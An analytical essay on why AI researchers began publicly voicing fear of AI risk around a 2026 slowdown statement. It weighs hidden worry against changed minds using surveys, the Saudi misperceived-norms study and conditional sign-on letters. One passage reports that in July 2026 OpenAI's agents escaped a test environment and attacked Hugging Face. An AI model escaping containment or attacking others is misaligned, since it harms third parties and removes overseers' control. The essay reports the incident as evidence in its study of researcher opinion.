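People with very different levels of worry signed the same text. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, wrote that the most likely outcomes were good but the risk of catastrophe was high enough to take seriously. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, also of Anthropic, called building something smarter than humans without knowing how to control it "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do". Danny Sawyer of Google signed although he thought a badly planned attempt to pace AI could do more harm than good.

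The statement doesn't mention extinction. thezvi thinks it is about as explicit as it could have been without losing important signatories, and that many of them would not have signed if it had included the word "stop". Nate Soares complained that it was "still softpedaling". He thought its opening, which says that a dramatically better future "is not guaranteed", was far too mild when experts disagreed over whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation was 2–20% or above 90%.

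Coxon and Hubinger both signed the July statement. Six weeks later, both warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. Anyone who had judged them by the statement alone would have underestimated how worried they were. The public list of signatories made it common knowledge that many insiders wanted the tools to slow AI down, but it didn't show how afraid they were.

Some of them signed specifically to create common knowledge. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, gave this as his reason. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote that coordination would become possible once people in China, the United States and the various companies saw that the others also wanted to slow down.

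Klingner's comment points to a reason for waiting that is unrelated to stigma. A company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to rivals, and may not make the world safer. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem this way. An executive could therefore speak openly about the danger and still refuse to slow down until rivals did. Thresholds for slowing down are easy to confuse with thresholds for speaking, because in both cases people act once enough others have.

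Other people soon took up the idea. On 4 September, a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) called on the companies to negotiate a pacing agreement that outsiders could verify. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay saying that the industry must improve AI's capabilities more slowly. Altman and Musk agreed with him the same day, and Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* reports that Hassabis also supported him. The executives may have been waiting for one of them to go first, but they had also all seen the same alarming events that summer.

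Researchers and executives came to speak openly over several years, without any single event that everyone accepted as proof. This fits Grace's account of partial signals better than Yudkowsky's expectation that alarm would stay embarrassing. But Yudkowsky was also concerned with whether people would act, and pacing AI development is much harder than endorsing the idea.

### Hidden worry or changed minds

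Suppose 20 out of 1,000 researchers publicly voice worry one year, and 120 do so three years later. Perhaps 400 were worried all along, and the share of them who spoke rose from 5% to 30%. Or perhaps the share who spoke stayed at 30%, and the number who were worried rose from about 67 to 400 as people changed their minds. The public record would look the same either way, but confidential surveys would show worry steady at 40% in the first case and rising from about 7% to 40% in the second.

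Surveys suggest that the worry researchers voiced in 2023 was something they had already held privately, rather than a new fear. In AI Impacts' surveys, the median probability researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome was about 5% both before and after the extinction statement, and the share giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. These numbers should have risen if researchers had become much more afraid between the surveys.

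However, the 2023 survey covered six venues and the previous one only two, so the respondents came from different groups. In 2023, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey. A researcher who still puts the risk at 5% has more reason to speak about it if the danger seems closer. Surveys of conference authors can also miss a change of mind among the few famous scientists and executives whose statements make the news.

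Those people's own accounts mostly suggest that they changed their minds. Hinton and Bengio described revising their views. Amodei wrote in his September essay, quoted in The American Conservative's *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown*, that "over the last few months" he had become convinced that the industry needed to pace its progress. Max Kaufmann of Anthropic commented beneath the July statement that things were going "a lot faster than I had thought even a year ago". Matthew Rahtz, who had worked on testing AI capabilities for three years, called the recent pace a shock.

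The copy that akrolsmir saved has comments from 70 people, none of whom says they had previously hidden their worry. That isn't strong evidence that none had, because admitting it would be embarrassing and people often misremember what they used to think. Coxon's testimony about executives' private fears suggests that some people do hide their worry. Altman said that pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI "in recent weeks", so in his case the private conversation did come before the public statement. But a company may take a few weeks to decide what to say in public without hiding a long-held fear.

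In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide for companies by the law firm Holland & Knight, says the industry experienced this as a wake-up call. Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, gave it as a reason for signing. The incident may have changed some researchers' minds, because it was new evidence that AI companies could lose control of their systems. It may also have made people who were already worried readier to speak, because it gave them an example from the news that nobody could dismiss as science fiction. The timing alone can't distinguish between these effects.

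The most useful data would come from asking the same researchers for confidential estimates of AI risk every few months and recording when each of them spoke publicly. If those who spoke were revealing worry they had previously hidden, their private estimates would already have been high for some time. If they had changed their minds, their estimates would have risen shortly before they spoke. Dated private messages could show the same thing, though companies are unlikely to release them.

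Asking researchers in advance what would change their minds would also help. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggested asking machine learning researchers what their personal fire alarm would be, or what they were confident AI would not achieve within a certain number of years. If a researcher had said in 2024 that an escape like the one in July would frighten them, and then became frightened when it happened, that would be good evidence of a changed mind. If they spoke up only after their chief executive did, fear of speaking would be a more likely explanation.

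No such data exist for the people who signed in 2026. AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024, long before the escape, and the more recent survey on slowing AI development may not be comparable with it.

### Correcting misperceptions in Saudi Arabia

If people keep quiet because they misjudge what their peers think, correcting them should change what they do. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, tested this with young married men in Saudi Arabia, where custom required a woman to get a male guardian's approval before taking a job. J-PAL's *The Effects of Misperceptions of Social Norms on Female Labor Force Participation* gives the sample as 500 men. In a clear case of pluralistic ignorance, most of the men privately supported women working outside the home but substantially underestimated how many similar men agreed. *Understanding Cultural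 Constraints to Female Labor Force* (2021) puts support at 87%.

Bursztyn and two fellow economists told a random part of the sample how many of the others supported women working. They then let the men sign up their wives for a job-matching service, at some cost to themselves. Men who had learned the true figure were more willing to do so, and about four months later their wives were more likely to have applied and interviewed for jobs outside the home. In a separate experiment with a local company, women who learned the true level of support were more likely to switch to a job outside the home.

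Because the economists chose at random whom to tell, the information must have caused the difference. They also measured what people did, not just what they said. But applying for a job isn't the same as getting one. The study also covered only one country, and the Institute for Gender and the Economy, a research centre, says more research is needed on whether similar information would change behaviour elsewhere.

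A later study repeated some of the questions with male and female students at King Saud University in Riyadh. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* reports that they also underestimated support for women working, but that the pattern was very different for questions about how a woman's job affects her family. People can therefore misjudge their peers' views on a general principle without similarly misjudging their views on its consequences. An AI researcher might likewise know how many colleagues think a catastrophe is plausible but not how many want to slow down, so correcting misperceptions about one question might not correct them about the other.

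The Saudi result is encouraging only where researchers also underestimate how many of their peers agree with them. In the 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, the average guess about catastrophe was already right, and the true figure was 36%, compared with 87% in the Saudi study. Telling those researchers the true figure would have changed some individuals' guesses, but it wouldn't have revealed a hidden majority. Saudi husbands could also act on what they learned by filling in a form, while a researcher who speaks publicly still has to face people who disagree.

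### Letters that wait for enough names

An organiser can remove the risk of going first by collecting signatures privately and publishing them only if there are enough. Each person states how many others must sign before they will. The organiser then finds the largest number N for which at least N people would sign alongside N − 1 others, and publishes those names together. If no such number exists, only the organiser learns who was willing.

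In the earlier example of ten people with different thresholds, raising one threshold from 1 to 2 left only one person speaking. All ten would sign a conditional letter, because even the most cautious person needs only nine others. In a department of 100, suppose 20 people would sign if at least 10 others did, another 30 would sign if at least 40 others did, and the remaining 50 never would. Nobody would start if people had to speak one at a time, but 50 would sign a conditional letter.

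Signing in large numbers can also protect people from punishment. If a company is willing to dismiss five employees over a letter, five signatories could all lose their jobs, but each of 500 would face a 1% risk. Pacing the Frontier appeared with more than a thousand entries at once, which gave its supporters similar protection without requiring anyone to set a formal condition.

TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* describes a letter on military uses of AI, for which the employees gave a related reason. They accused US officials of trying to divide the companies by making each fear the other would give in, and wrote, "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand."

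A conditional letter needs an organiser whom people trust not to leak their names. The condition may also be the wrong one, since a researcher may care less about how many people sign than about whether their own manager does. If the letter fails, the organiser can't tell whether the people who didn't sign were afraid or unconvinced. The wording also limits what the letter can reveal, since a mild one may attract many people who would have signed something stronger, as Coxon and Hubinger presumably would have.

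### When the truth makes people quieter

Publishing researchers' real views could also lead them to express less concern. AE Studio found that effective altruists overestimated how promising their peers considered work on AI risk. If some of them had been exaggerating their own enthusiasm to fit in, they could stop once they learned what their peers really thought.

Researchers may stop speaking openly when they learn that fewer colleagues agree with them than they thought, even if the true figure is fairly high. Suppose 36 of a department's 100 researchers are worried. Half of them think 50% of the department agrees with them, and the other half think 20% does. If each will speak only when they believe at least 30% agree, 18 speak at first, and all 36 speak after the department publishes the true figure of 36%. If each needs 40% instead, 18 speak at first and none do after the figure is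 published.

Deference can also lower researchers' estimates, depending on which average they see. On AI Impacts' general question about extinction in 2023, the mean answer was 16.2% and the median was 5%. If every respondent saw the median and moved halfway towards it, the mean would fall to 10.6% and the median would stay at 5%. If they saw the mean and moved halfway towards it, the mean would stay at 16.2% and the median would rise to 10.6%. The same survey could therefore make the field sound calmer or more alarmed, although both averages are accurate. Publishing the full spread of answers would show a researcher whose estimate is 30% that others had given similar numbers, which neither average does.
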